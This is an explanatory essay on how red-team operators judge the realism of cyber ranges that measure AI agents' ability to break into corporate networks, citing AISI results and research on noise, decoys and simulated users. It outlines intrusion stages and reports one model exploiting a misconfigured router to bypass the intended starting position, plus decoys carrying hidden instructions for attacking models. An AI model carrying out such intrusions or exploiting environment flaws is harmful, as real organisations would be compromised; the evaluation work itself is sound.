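# How Red-Team Operators Judge the Realism of Simulated Networks Used to Test AI Agents

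## Simulated networks for testing AI agents, and the people who judge them

A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for training or testing. Most ranges are used to train people, but in the last few years AI evaluators have also begun building them to measure how well an AI agent (a language model that can run programs and act on the results) can break into a company's network without human help. These ranges contain several machines, often separated by firewalls, and each machine has its own operating system, accounts and files.

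Many of the published results come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. When AISI reports that a model took over a simulated company, what this means for real companies depends on how closely the simulation resembles them. Red-team operators are among the few people who have seen enough company networks from the attacker's side to judge the resemblance. They are security professionals who attack an organisation's network with its permission, imitating a real intruder.

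### An intrusion in a five-machine network

A small surveying firm might have five computers: the bookkeeper's PC, the IT technician's PC, a file server for shared documents, a backup server that copies everything at night, and a domain controller. The domain controller runs Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts, machines and permissions. When the bookkeeper logs in each morning, the domain controller checks her password and determines what she may open. Anyone who controls it also controls the other four computers. Organisations like Active Directory because it puts all this management in one place, but its wide use makes it a common target for attackers, according to Packt's *Designing and Building a Vulnerable Active Directory Lab*.

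The intruder in this story already has access to the bookkeeper's PC and her login, perhaps because she opened a malicious attachment. Testers call this starting point assumed compromise. The stages that follow have standard names, and *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, arranges them in a cycle from the first scan to control of the domain.

Reconnaissance means finding out which machines, accounts and data a network holds and how they are connected. Any employee can look up much of this in the directory, so the intruder soon learns the names of the other machines and that the technician's account has administrator rights on the backup server. The file server also looks promising, but the intruder spends an afternoon searching it and finds thousands of survey drawings and nothing else of interest.

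The bookkeeper's account has few rights, so the intruder next needs privilege escalation, which means gaining more rights on a machine or network than one started with. A maintenance program on her PC runs with full rights, and years ago somebody left its folder open for anyone to change. By changing what the program does, the intruder becomes administrator of the PC and can read parts of it that were closed before, including one where the technician saved a login while repairing a printer.

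The intruder uses that login to get onto the backup server. Moving from one compromised machine to others in the same network is called lateral movement. The nightly backups include a copy of the domain controller, with the secrets that protect every account in the firm. The intruder uses these secrets to log in to the domain controller as its administrator, which gives the intruder control of the whole network.

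An attack path is a chain of weaknesses and permissions that leads from the starting point to the goal. In a real firm, it forms over years through small choices made for convenience. Most attack paths in a range are planted paths, meaning that the builders put them there on purpose.

### How an evaluator tests and scores an agent

When an AI agent plays the intruder, the evaluators give it an attacking machine, typically a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software) running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with the usual security-testing tools. A program around the model, called the scaffold, runs the model's commands on that machine and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next command. The evaluators state a goal at the start and do not intervene after that. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents on Zero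 Energy, a newer and harder AISI range, began with a Kali machine, a network connection, one stated objective and no account in the company's directory.

A run ends when the agent reaches the goal or exhausts its budget. Evaluators set the budget in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI has allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on its main corporate range. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the price of such a run at about $85 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and at $1.19 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts with any of these models cost less than a day of an expert's time, so evaluators can afford to repeat a test and report how often the model succeeds.

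Evaluators count the steps an agent completes, because few early models came close to finishing a range and a pass or fail would have given little information about them. For the surveyors' network, the builders might list six steps: list the machines, discover the technician's rights, take over the bookkeeper's PC, find the saved login, enter the backup server, and control the domain controller. An agent that takes over the PC but overlooks the login scores three out of six. AISI plots the average number of completed steps against the tokens used and marks the main milestones, which helps distinguish a slow model from one that has stopped making progress.

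AISI concedes that the curve alone doesn't show whether a model stops because it lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or because it can't stay on course through a long task. Counting steps also works only if someone has planted a path in advance.

### From hacking puzzles to ranges

AISI's own testing began with something simpler, capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), which are self-contained hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string, the flag. Ghanem (2025) explained their appeal in a February talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. AISI often had only a short time with a new model before its release, and a program can mark a CTF by comparing the agent's answer with the flag. Public competitions also provide a human baseline, because hundreds of people have tried the same puzzle and the organisers know how long the first solver took. But those people also publish their solutions,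 which may end up in a model's training data. AISI also commissioned its own puzzles, but then had to find people to solve them to get a human baseline.

Ghanem criticizes CTFs for what they leave out. Nearly all of them run only Linux, so they don't measure skill with Windows, which an attacker on a corporate network needs. If a CTF has a network at all, it consists of a few containers, lightweight compartments that share one operating system, and every container can reach every other, so one quick scan reveals the whole network. The surveyors' intruder would finish reconnaissance there in a minute and would have no file server full of drawings to search. Ghanem called much of this searching "incredibly boring", which is a good reason to leave it out of competitions, but also thought it was probably one of the bottlenecks where the difference between people and models matters most. CTFs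 are scored by matching a string, which proves that the agent found something, but a real intruder has to carry data out of the network or make something happen in it. Hardly any CTF includes decent monitoring, so agents rarely need to avoid detection.

The ranges that AISI set out to build run on large physical servers, each hosting many virtual machines that can use any operating system. Firewalls separate parts of the network. Graders can check for effects, such as whether the agent interfered with an emulated industrial controller. AISI had considered adding firewalls to its existing containers but decided against it because Windows machines and realistic monitoring would still have been difficult. The builders also wanted the contents of the machines to be consistent with each other, so that a document in one part of the network might reveal the layout of another. Ghanem doubted that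 software that assembles ranges automatically from a stock of weaknesses could easily produce this consistency.

Existing ranges did not fill the gap. Those built for training people tend to demonstrate one weakness at a time and offer few ways to go wrong. Some of those built for AI dated from the early 2020s and suited the much more limited systems of that period. Ghanem guesses that nobody had built better ones because the people with the skills are busy defending real networks.

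CTFs are still useful despite these faults, which come from habit and from the puzzles' origin in competitions. Ghanem granted that a builder could fix each fault separately, for example by adding a monitor or some decoy machines. But there is some evidence that ranges measure something a good set of puzzles would miss. AISI found DeepSeek V4-Pro about as good as Claude Opus 4.5 on its short, self-contained tasks. On the institute's main range, the same model fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leaders in hacking when it came out. The short tasks alone would therefore have overstated the ability of DeepSeek's model. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence, though, because it has dozens of short tasks and only a few ranges.

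### The Last Ones

That main range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of a network). The planted path has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to the takeover of the entire network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, and no defenders are present. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the simulated company's network as "small, weakly defended".

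No model finished the range until April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. If three attempts reached all 32 steps, the other seven must have averaged only about 18, little more than halfway. The same model solved 73% of AISI's expert-level CTFs, which test skills one at a time. The two rates come from different tasks and token budgets, so the exact gap between them means little, but the lower rate on the range is consistent with chaining many steps being difficult in itself. AISI also found that the model's results were still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so 3 out of 10 is a lower bound on what it could do with more tokens.

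Others followed within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In the summer AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), counted four released models that had solved it, the best in 7 of 10 attempts. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) added Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, which succeeded once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. By August the range, which no model could finish in March, had become much less useful for telling the strongest models apart.

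### What red-team operators do, and where they meet ranges

A CTF player knows that the puzzle has a tested solution, but a red-team operator has no such assurance. The client names something worth protecting, such as the payroll or the domain controller, agrees with the operator on what is off limits, and pays to find out whether any route leads to the target. Ghanem described attacking a corporate network as open-ended exploration, in which the attacker must avoid detection and may chain several weaknesses together only to find that they lead nowhere. The operator must also avoid disrupting the client's business, and must explain afterwards how the intrusion worked so that the client can close the route. Many operators enjoy CTFs and learned some of their craft from them, but their work, unlike CTFs, also teaches them what ordinary networks look like from the inside and how much of what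 those networks contain is useless to an attacker.

Evaluators draw on this knowledge most directly when they hire operators to build the range. The American security company SpecterOps, which attacks clients' networks professionally, sells ranges for AI testing. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* promises scenarios made of attack paths from actual engagements, the company's "greatest hits", and includes a note from AISI thanking it for designing and building the ranges behind the institute's research on multi-step attacks. This is advertising, and the results of 2026 have contradicted one of its selling points, that current models struggle with long chains of attack. The claim that the scenarios come from actual engagements is more plausible, given who the customer is. But greatest hits are attacks that worked, and products seldom include an operator's unsuccessful weeks, which are also part of what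 real networks are like.

Operators may also review a range that others have built, looking for anything that would seem wrong to a working attacker. Not every reviewer is an attacker. Zorz reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which works mainly on defence, helped review the security architecture for Zero Energy.

The human baseline for a range is the time an expert would need to complete it, such as 20 hours for The Last Ones. It makes a count of steps easier for a layman to grasp, but it has to come from somebody's experience, and the best source is timing experts at work. AISI did this for over a third of its short tasks. For the rest it relied on experts' estimates, which it says could be too high or too low. The 20-hour figure is also an estimate. Even a measured time depends on who was timed, and many people who count as "cyber experts" have never broken into a company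 network.

Finally, somebody has to review what the agents did. Each run leaves a log of every command and its output, which is often far too long to study in full. Ghanem described how AISI uses automatic graders to summarise where agents get stuck across hundreds or thousands of runs, and has experts give the model hints to see how close it is to a solution. A specialist's reading can change how a result is interpreted. In April 2026 Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range built around industrial control systems. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was poor at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the range's ordinary office IT.

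## What it means for a range to be realistic

People who call a range realistic may mean that its machines behave like real ones, that it resembles most companies' networks, or only that it is big and hard to break into. The SpecterOps brochure (2026) combines several of these meanings. It advertises environments "significantly larger and more complex" than CTFs, built to challenge experienced professionals, and contrasts them with "synthetic scenarios". A range can have any of these qualities without the others, so calling a range unrealistic doesn't identify which quality it lacks.

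### Fidelity and representativeness

Fidelity is how closely a feature of a range behaves like the same feature in a real network. The idea comes from older work on simulation, much of it military. Hughes and Rolek (2003), in *Fidelity and Validity*, adopt a working group's definition of fidelity as the degree to which a simulation reproduces "the state and behavior of a real world object" in a way that someone can measure or perceive. The group added that anyone who describes a simulation's fidelity should name the standard used to judge it.

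Since each feature has its own fidelity, no single figure describes a whole range. *BYOT-CPS* (2026), which presents a testbed for internet-connected devices, separates node fidelity (genuine operating systems and services), attacker fidelity (the tools that real attackers use) and topology fidelity (several network segments with configurable routing and delays). Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, runs genuine Windows systems, but Zorz reports that AISI turned off a group of Windows protections because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The group includes Credential Guard, which keeps login secrets in a compartment that even an administrator can't normally read, so operators who specialize in stealing logins would want to know it was off before reading the results.

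Researchers can measure some kinds of fidelity directly. *Lessons Learned from 10k Experiments to Compare Virtual and Physical Testbeds*, by Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues, describes three years of such work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. A program on one machine requested fixed web pages from a server on another, and the team recorded activity in the program, the operating system and the network. The program made nearly the same sequence of requests to the operating system on physical and virtual machines, but the network drivers cut the data into packets differently. Slides by Crussell (2019) put the virtual testbed within 10% of the physical one. Such differences would hardly affect an agent that reads files and tries passwords, though they might affect one that relies on precise timing. These measurements all concern fetching web pages, and it is hard to imagine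 a similar measurement for the contents of a file server or the habits of an IT department.

Representativeness is how typical a range is of the real networks someone wants to draw conclusions about. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the fictional company's own premises, with no cloud service to manage logins, no real users and no clutter from older systems. AISI called a fully on-premises network "unusual today". Restoring Credential Guard would improve the range's fidelity but would not make it more representative.

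A single network can hardly represent a varied population, so representativeness is better judged across a set of ranges. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides eight ranges with 156 internal machines in total, including company wikis, systems for building software and AI applications. An evaluator still has to say which companies these eight networks represent.

### Difficulty, size and coherence

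Difficulty is how likely a given attacker is to fail, and it can change while the network stays the same. Liu and colleagues tested agents on the same machines at three levels of difficulty. At the hardest level, agents got only the address of the entry point. The next level added a map of the network, and the easiest added specific known weaknesses and hints. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks without this help and 46.3% with more concrete hints. A disgruntled employee may well have a map of the network, but few intruders receive one, so a reviewer might object that hints make the attacker's situation less realistic.

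Size is easier to separate from realism. The surveyors' network is ordinary even though it has only five computers. Adding 200 identical PCs would lengthen every scan and make the network less like a surveying firm's. Extra machines help when they change what the attacker has to do, for instance when there are too many to try them all.

A network is coherent if its parts fit one consistent story. If the surveyors' file server held a dentist's invoices, an operator would wonder how they got there, even if each invoice were flawless. Ghanem doubted that automatic assembly could provide this consistency. A coherent network can still be untidy. Real networks are full of contradictions because companies merge, rename departments and forget to close old accounts, but a long-serving employee could explain most of them. A range with two naming schemes and a reason for both may therefore be more realistic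 than one where everything matches.

### Some awkward cases

Suppose a builder makes an exact copy of one very unusual company's network. The copy has perfect fidelity and is as coherent as the original. If the company uses it to find out whether an agent could break in, the copy is also perfectly representative, because the conclusion concerns only that company. But an evaluator who used the same copy to estimate the danger to companies in general might learn almost nothing.

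The Zero Energy range is harder to attack than many real networks. It has three Active Directory forests (a forest is one self-contained installation), a dedicated workstation for administrators, and internal traffic that is signed or encrypted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed there every time, but that should not reassure the surveyors, because their network has none of these protections. They would learn more from a success on a hard range, but only about the defences it includes. Zero Energy had no security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches a network for intrusions and responds to them. A company with weaker technical controls and an alert SOC could be harder to attack in some respects.

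A crude range that still ranks agents in the right order is a harder case for anyone who values realism. If a few containers with made-up files reliably rank the better attacker first, they are good enough for deciding which of two models needs stricter safeguards. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026), a paper on simulated networks for defensive AI, accepts highly abstract networks for simple problems if builders check them against a high-fidelity network or real data. Without that check, a ranking can be right by luck and fail on the next model. AISI's short tasks may have failed in this way with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than its results on those tasks suggested.

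A range may also fool an agent but not an operator, who might notice that every account in the directory was created on the same afternoon. If the agent never looks at the dates, it will act as it would in a real company, and its score is still valid. But a later agent may check them, and if the builders added the planted login a day after everything else, the dates would reveal it and the agent would get credit for reconnaissance it had not done. The operator's complaint is therefore worth acting on even when it doesn't affect the current result. A range that passes an operator's inspection may still fail to fool an agent, since an agent that reads thousands of files may spot repetition that a person would miss.

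### Realism depends on the question

The unusual company's network was a good test for one purpose and a poor one for another. Hughes and Rolek call a simulation's suitability for a particular purpose its validity, and hold that neither fidelity nor validity guarantees the other. They discuss an anti-aircraft missile battery whose radar normally tracks its target automatically, so a simulation could ignore how well the crew tracks by hand. When the enemy jams the radar, the crew often has to take over, and its errors send the missile to the wrong place. Whether the simulation needs to represent the crew's skill therefore depends on whether the question involves jamming.

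The US Department of Defense applies the same principle to all simulations that support its decisions. DoD (2024) defines validation as finding out how accurately a simulation represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Its officials certify a simulation for a stated use, which includes the problem to be solved, how they will apply the simulation and the kind of output they expect.

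Which faults matter in a cyber range depends on what it is used for. The Last Ones has no SOC, which is a serious fault if the question is about a bank but may be accurate for a small firm where nobody watches the network at night. For comparing two models, equal conditions matter more than resemblance to a typical company. The US Department of Energy, describing its Stormbreaker platform for testing AI agents, says a fixed set of challenges is useful for "apples-to-apples comparisons" but warns that it can fail to show how a system will perform in a changing environment.

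Ranges used for training have different needs. Hwang and Bush (2015), in *Operational Exercise Integration Recommendations for DoD Cyber Ranges*, distinguish commanders, who need to see how an attack affects their operation, from network defenders, who need a convincing "trail of bits" to follow. Recorded network traffic may serve defenders badly even though it is genuine. Hwang and Bush rate it high for realism but low for dynamism, because it can't respond to anything a trainee does. They prefer simulated traffic for exercises because it can respond.

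| Question | What has to be right | What can be rough |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two models is the better attacker? | Equal conditions; tasks that use the skills in dispute; enough spread in difficulty to separate the models | Resemblance to any particular company |
| Could an agent break into small firms? | Common software and cloud services; ordinary mistakes in permissions; as little monitoring as such firms have | Elaborate defences; large numbers of machines |
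| Could an agent break into a well-defended bank? | Up-to-date systems; separated networks; working security software; staff who investigate alerts and respond | Systems that no attacker could reach or use |
| Can trainees detect and stop an intruder? | Logs, alerts and everyday activity; a network that reacts to the trainees | The intruder's own choices, which can follow a script |

If realism depends on the question a test is meant to answer, a builder could excuse any fault by choosing a convenient question afterwards. Stating the intended use before the test, as the Department of Defense does, removes most of that freedom. For example, an evaluator who has said that a test measures danger to banks can't justify a missing security operations center by telling a reviewer that the range represents a small firm.

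### The Lincoln Laboratory principles

Hwang and Bush worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre funded by the US government, and wrote their report after observing a military cyber exercise. The report includes twelve "design mantras" for guiding and grading the components of a range. They took these, with slight changes, from earlier work by Varia and colleagues.

Most of the twelve principles concern the range as a measuring instrument. Its staff should be able to start a scenario at the push of a button, monitor its progress, repeat it exactly and trace every result to a time, a set of inputs and a configuration. The recording equipment should not disturb the systems under test, and quick preliminary checks should expose simple faults before an event begins. Other principles make the range easy to rearrange, extend and reuse. Only the last, tunable fidelity, directly concerns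 resemblance to the real world, so a range could satisfy the other eleven without resembling any company. Tunable fidelity calls for "the right fidelity in the right place at the right time", because realistic inputs are expensive and many scenarios don't need them.

These eleven still matter, as an accident on Zero Energy shows. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router let a model fake connections from inside the range and reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones, so it started from a better position than AISI had intended. In DoD's terms, this was a failure of verification, the check that a simulation matches its builders' design. The fault might still pass validation, which compares the simulation with the world, because real companies misconfigure routers too. An operator asked only whether the network looked realistic could have approved it despite the fault.

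Hwang and Bush also want measurements that anyone can repeat, and they are wary of metrics that rest on "gut checks" or "eye tests". An operator's verdict that a file server looks wrong is an eye test. Hughes and Rolek would accept that verdict, because they think people can measure fidelity but have to judge validity, which requires close knowledge of both the real thing and the simulation's purpose. The two positions are compatible if a program scores the agents and people decide whether the range suits the question being studied.

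### What realism costs

The first argument against more realism is its cost. According to Hughes and Rolek, early spending buys a lot of fidelity, but later spending buys less and less. In 2015 Hwang and Bush found that builders tended to build the whole range at the highest fidelity that any part of the test required, because they had no easy way to replace unimportant parts with simple simulations.

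Realism also makes tests harder to repeat, especially when people defend the network. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research institute RAND, note that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive and depend on the defenders' skill. If an agent fails one day and succeeds the next, the defenders may simply have performed worse the second time. Giving the attacker more freedom also makes automatic grading harder, because the attacker can do damage in ways that nobody listed beforehand. On a fixed budget, an evaluator might learn more from a hundred runs on a simple range than from three on an elaborate one.

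This is a good reason not to make every part of a range realistic, but a weak reason to simplify the features that the question depends on. A hundred runs without defenders give a precise answer, but not to the bank's question. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that assessments probably need active defenders despite the cost, because agents are now too capable for the simpler settings.

Making a range more realistic doesn't always make grading harder. Zero Energy has no planted path, but the agents' goal was to recover one password hash (a scrambled form of a password) belonging to the research domain's built-in administrator account. A program can check that string as easily as the flag in a CTF. The drawbacks were that the goal was narrow, which AISI listed among the test's limitations, and that weaker models couldn't get partial credit. The runs were affordable, with a median of $168 and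 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 and 42.6 hours for the older GPT-6 Astra.

Liu and colleagues made a similar compromise. Their software resets each range between runs and checks the machines for evidence of what the agent did instead of relying on the agent's account. Some of their ranges include decoy machines and security software, which behave more consistently across runs than human defenders do, but less inventively.

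### Published checks on security testbeds

The literature on testbeds gives builders limited help in deciding which features are worth the money. *Design Considerations for Building Credible Security Testbeds* (2019) tabulates testbeds for industrial control systems, with the qualities their builders wanted and the ways they validated the result. For several, including one from the University of Alabama in Huntsville whose requirements included fidelity, the entry under validation is "Not Mentioned". A team at Lancaster University did better by comparing its testbed with a standard reference model and with earlier testbeds, but the earlier testbeds are a useful standard only if somebody had checked them.

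*A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description, Generation, and Execution*, by Garg, Boualouache and colleagues, reviewed 107 publications from 2010 to 2025 and listed behavioural fidelity and reproducibility among seven open challenges. Tarman, Rollins and colleagues studied reproducibility by repeating another group's experiment on a different testbed and proposing ways to compare the results. Agreement between testbeds suggests that a finding doesn't depend on one laboratory's equipment, but both testbeds may differ from real networks in the same way.

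The Sandia team avoided this problem by comparing its virtual machines with physical ones, a comparison that took thousands of runs for one simple task. Doing the same for a company network would require a company willing to lend its network, so evaluators turn to operators who have already seen many company networks from the inside.

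## Reconnaissance and the noise of a working organisation

An operator who gets into an unfamiliar company network expects most of what is there to be useless. Some accounts belong to people who left years ago, some servers have names nobody can explain, and shared drives hold several versions of the same price list. Enterprise noise is the ordinary activity, files, accounts and leftovers of a working organisation that have no bearing on the attack. Much of reconnaissance is sorting through it. People who build simulated networks tend to leave it out because it takes a lot of work to create and adds nothing to the planted attack path.

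### What a bare range lacks

People produce much of the noise. The surveyors' bookkeeper logs in at half past eight, mails invoices and opens the same spreadsheet all day. An intruder can read her mail to find out who looks after the backups, and can time connections to the file server to look like part of her working day. In a range without users, the agent may have no normal traffic to blend into. This makes little difference on The Last Ones, where AISI didn't penalise actions that would set off alerts, but it matters when somebody is monitoring the network. Missing users can also make a range harder, because the agent has nobody to trick and fewer left-behind logins to find. Ghanem said in 2025 that AISI did not yet evaluate whether an agent could get further by manipulating people inside the network.

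Stale accounts slow an intruder down. The surveyors might have five computers and nineteen accounts, including those of three interns, a retired partner and the office scanner. An intruder has to find out which accounts still work and which have useful rights. If a range has only six accounts and each serves a purpose, the agent can examine them all in a minute, and the one with unusual rights stands out.

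Real networks also contain machines that nobody can account for. If the surveyors had kept the old PC that once ran their plotter, an intruder might spend an hour on it before concluding that it was useless. Machine names can be unhelpful too. If the founder named the backup server after a dog, an intruder would have to connect to it to learn what it was, whereas an agent that saw the name BACKUP01 would know where to go next. Plenty of real companies use names like BACKUP01, so an operator would object only if every name in a range were that helpful.

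Real networks also contain dead ends. A saved login may fail because a technician has since changed the password, or a program with a well-known vulnerability may already be patched. Ghanem thought CTFs were very unlikely to contain substantial red herrings (things that look like a way in but aren't), and that training ranges were little better.

Builders seldom add anything that serves no purpose, so in a bare range almost every oddity is a clue. A single text file on an otherwise empty desktop is probably there for the agent to find. An agent that habitually follows up every oddity benefits from this even if it doesn't suspect a test. Zero Energy had no planted path, so it offered fewer such clues, but it was so small and tidy that the models still had few places to look.

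### One useful file among 40,000

Old files are the easiest kind of noise to quantify. Suppose a range has 200 files, one of which contains a login the agent needs. A mid-sized company might have 2 million files, 50 of which contain a working login. The company has more useful files, but an agent that opens a file at random is 200 times less likely to find a useful one (1 in 40,000 rather than 1 in 200).

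If *K* of *N* files are useful and the agent reads the files in random order, it will read (*N* + 1)/(*K* + 1) files on average to find the first useful one. The table is based on an assumed 2,000 tokens per file.

| Search | Files to choose from | Useful files | Files read, on average | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range, random order | 200 | 1 | about 100 | 0.2 million |
| Company, random order | 2,000,000 | 50 | about 39,200 | 78 million |
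| Company, after a keyword search | 2,040 | 40 | about 50 | 0.14 million |

With the 100 million tokens that AISI allows on The Last Ones, finding the login takes 0.2% of the agent's tokens in the range and 78% in the company. The agent can read 50,000 files before its tokens run out, so in about 28% of attempts it would run out before finding the login. Noise may also make an agent forget what it found earlier. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), long runs on The Last Ones use compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older parts of the agent's record with a summary. After the agent has read thousands of survey drawings, the summary may leave out a detail from the first hour.

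Competent attackers search for files instead of reading them in random order. A search command runs on the machine itself, so the agent uses tokens only for the command and its output. Suppose the agent searches 2 million files, 50 of them useful, for the word "password", and the search returns 40 of the useful files and one in every thousand of the rest. About 1 in 51 of the 2,040 results is useful, so the agent needs to read about 50 files. That takes 100,000 tokens, plus perhaps 40,000 for the list of names. Finding a login this way takes fewer tokens than finding one among 200 files by reading at random.

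The delay that noise causes an agent depends on how many useless items still look promising after a search. Two thousand old documents with expired passwords would slow it down more than two million holiday photographs, because the agent has to read the documents and perhaps try each password. Builders who want realistic reconnaissance on a small budget should probably concentrate on believable false leads.

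A fixed token budget also makes noise look like a bigger obstacle than it would be to a real intruder. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that rate, even the random search through 2 million files would add only about $180. The search could push a run past an evaluator's limit, but a criminal could pay for the extra tokens. The extra hours might matter more, since they give defenders longer to notice the intrusion.

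### Dull exploration

Ghanem suspected that people and models differ in how they handle dull exploration. *AEGIS* (2026), by Tung, Shi and colleagues at a cyber defence centre of the Singapore Armed Forces, reports such a difference. They ran two AI tools, Cochise and OpenHands, three times each on a 46-machine network from a large defence exercise. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both found machines, services and possible weaknesses every time, but neither got as far as lateral movement. Cochise kept working on minor weaknesses in one web server instead of looking for better openings elsewhere. OpenHands got into a machine but then scanned only one internal subnet.

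According to Tung and colleagues, skilled testers explore broadly before committing to a lead and move on when it yields little. This standard comes from the team's own experience, and infrastructure problems cut the runs off after 2 to 5.5 hours. Newer models have since taken over whole networks, so the result is weak evidence of what agents can do now. But it does show a kind of failure that a bare range would hide, because an agent that stubbornly sticks to one lead looks skilled when the only lead is the right one.

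Exploring a real network also yields indirect clues. At the surveyors' firm, an intruder might infer from an electrician's invoice for wiring a second office that there is another subnet to look for. Ghanem expected automatically assembled ranges to lack such clues, because they have to fit the layout of the whole network. Language models may have made them easier to produce since then, because a builder can now give a model the full network plan and ask for the paperwork.

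### Experiments with decoys

Some companies add false leads on purpose. A honeypot is a decoy machine with no real function, so anyone who connects to it is suspect. Defenders design decoys to attract attackers, so decoys differ from ordinary noise, but experiments with them still show how much a false lead hinders an agent.

In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 20 machines to attack, of which 12 were vulnerable and 8 were honeypots. The agent ran on o3-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, with a budget of $1 to $5. If nothing told it to stop, it wasted an average of $0.50 on each honeypot it entered. Checking an ordinary machine and finding no known weakness cost only $0.002 to $0.003, so the team calculated that 1,000 more such machines would add $2 to $3. One honeypot therefore cost as much as roughly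 170 to 250 machines with nothing to attack, the same pattern as in the file search. An extra $2 to $3 is a lot on a $5 budget, but it would be negligible in a $168 run on Zero Energy.

The team then gave the agent programs for recognising honeypots, which cut the waste to about $0.04 per honeypot. With these programs and a rule for choosing targets, the agent broke into an average of 3.66 real machines on a $5 budget, compared with 2.33 when it chose at random. The team did only three runs at each budget, and the setup favoured the agent. After a break-in, one program tested whether the machine could send data to an outside collector. The builders had blocked this on the honeypots and allowed it on the real machines, so the program sorted every machine correctly. Many companies also block outgoing connections from their real servers, and the program would have mistaken those servers for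 honeypots.

An agent's ability to recognise decoys may depend on its instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which the hacking agent Rouxii identified honeypots correctly in 97% of cases when its instructions listed telltale signs, and in 19% when they didn't. An evaluator who adds decoys to a range should therefore report what the agent was told about them. Recognising a decoy may not help an agent much, however, as *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites work by Prinos and colleagues in which agents kept acting on traps that they said they had recognised.

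*A Gingerbread House* also describes a stronger defence, which sends confirmed attackers to an isolated copy of the application. In one set of experiments, every successful attack hit the copy instead of the real targets. This defence goes well beyond noise, and so do decoys that contain hidden instructions to the attacking model. The decoys in *Optional Traps* (2026) are closer to what a range builder needs, because they are ordinary fake assets and a fake login. *Optional Traps* also notes that few studies compare deception with an equally well-protected network without it. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of an agent's failure the decoys caused.

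### Simulated users

Builders can produce everyday activity by giving each simulated user a timetable. *ACTING* (2026) describes a platform for connecting cyber ranges, on which trainers define each user's role, actions and the time of each action. Its "grey" users take no side in the exercise and do things such as creating files and browsing the web. A timetable is easy to repeat, but an observer can soon learn it. The "Droids" software in *Autonomous Cyber Operations Gym for Training and Evaluating AI Models for Defence* (2026) therefore randomises when its users browse websites and visit the file server. The simulated attackers use the same building blocks, which lets them work slowly and hide among the other users.

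GHOSTS, from Carnegie Mellon University, is a widely known tool of this kind. It runs simulated people, called NPCs after the non-player characters in video games, and a central program manages and monitors them. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) describes an industrial network testbed that uses GHOSTS to simulate users in five roles, including an engineering user and "victims" who might click on a phishing link. The latest version of GHOSTS can also use generative AI to control the NPCs. This makes them less predictable, but no two runs will be quite the same, which makes it harder to compare models under equal conditions.

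Simulating user activity doesn't by itself fill a file server with realistic documents. Dey, Costé and colleagues at Airbus and two French research institutions had worked on this problem by 2021, in *Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range*. They controlled each workstation from outside and used text-generating models to help write the users' conversations and documents. One aim was to make the environment credible to an attacker under observation.

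*PHASE* (2025), a paper on evaluating simulated human activity, cites a survey in which only about 8% of cyber ranges made realistic traffic their top priority. It also criticises two well-known simulators, CybORG and Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, for assuming, without checking against real data, that their simulated users behave like people.

The industrial testbed's builders concluded that a convincing user needs a role, knowledge to match it, plausible timing and dealings with colleagues. An operator can look for mistakes in each. A simulated bookkeeper might open survey drawings at random, which doesn't fit her role. Random timing spreads her work evenly over the day, while a real bookkeeper goes to lunch, takes a fortnight off in August and is busiest at the end of the month. Her mail may get no replies. If a language model writes the mail, each message may be convincing, but an operator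 who searches for a client named in one might find no matching job, drawing or payment. Some simulators are even easier to detect because they run as a program on the user's PC and appear in the list of running software.

### The DARPA tests

Security researchers learned more than twenty years ago that artificial background activity can affect a test. In 1998 and 1999, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detection systems, which look for attacks in a network, for the US military research agency DARPA. The laboratory couldn't use real traffic for privacy reasons, so it synthesised the everyday traffic of an imaginary Air Force base and mixed attacks into it.

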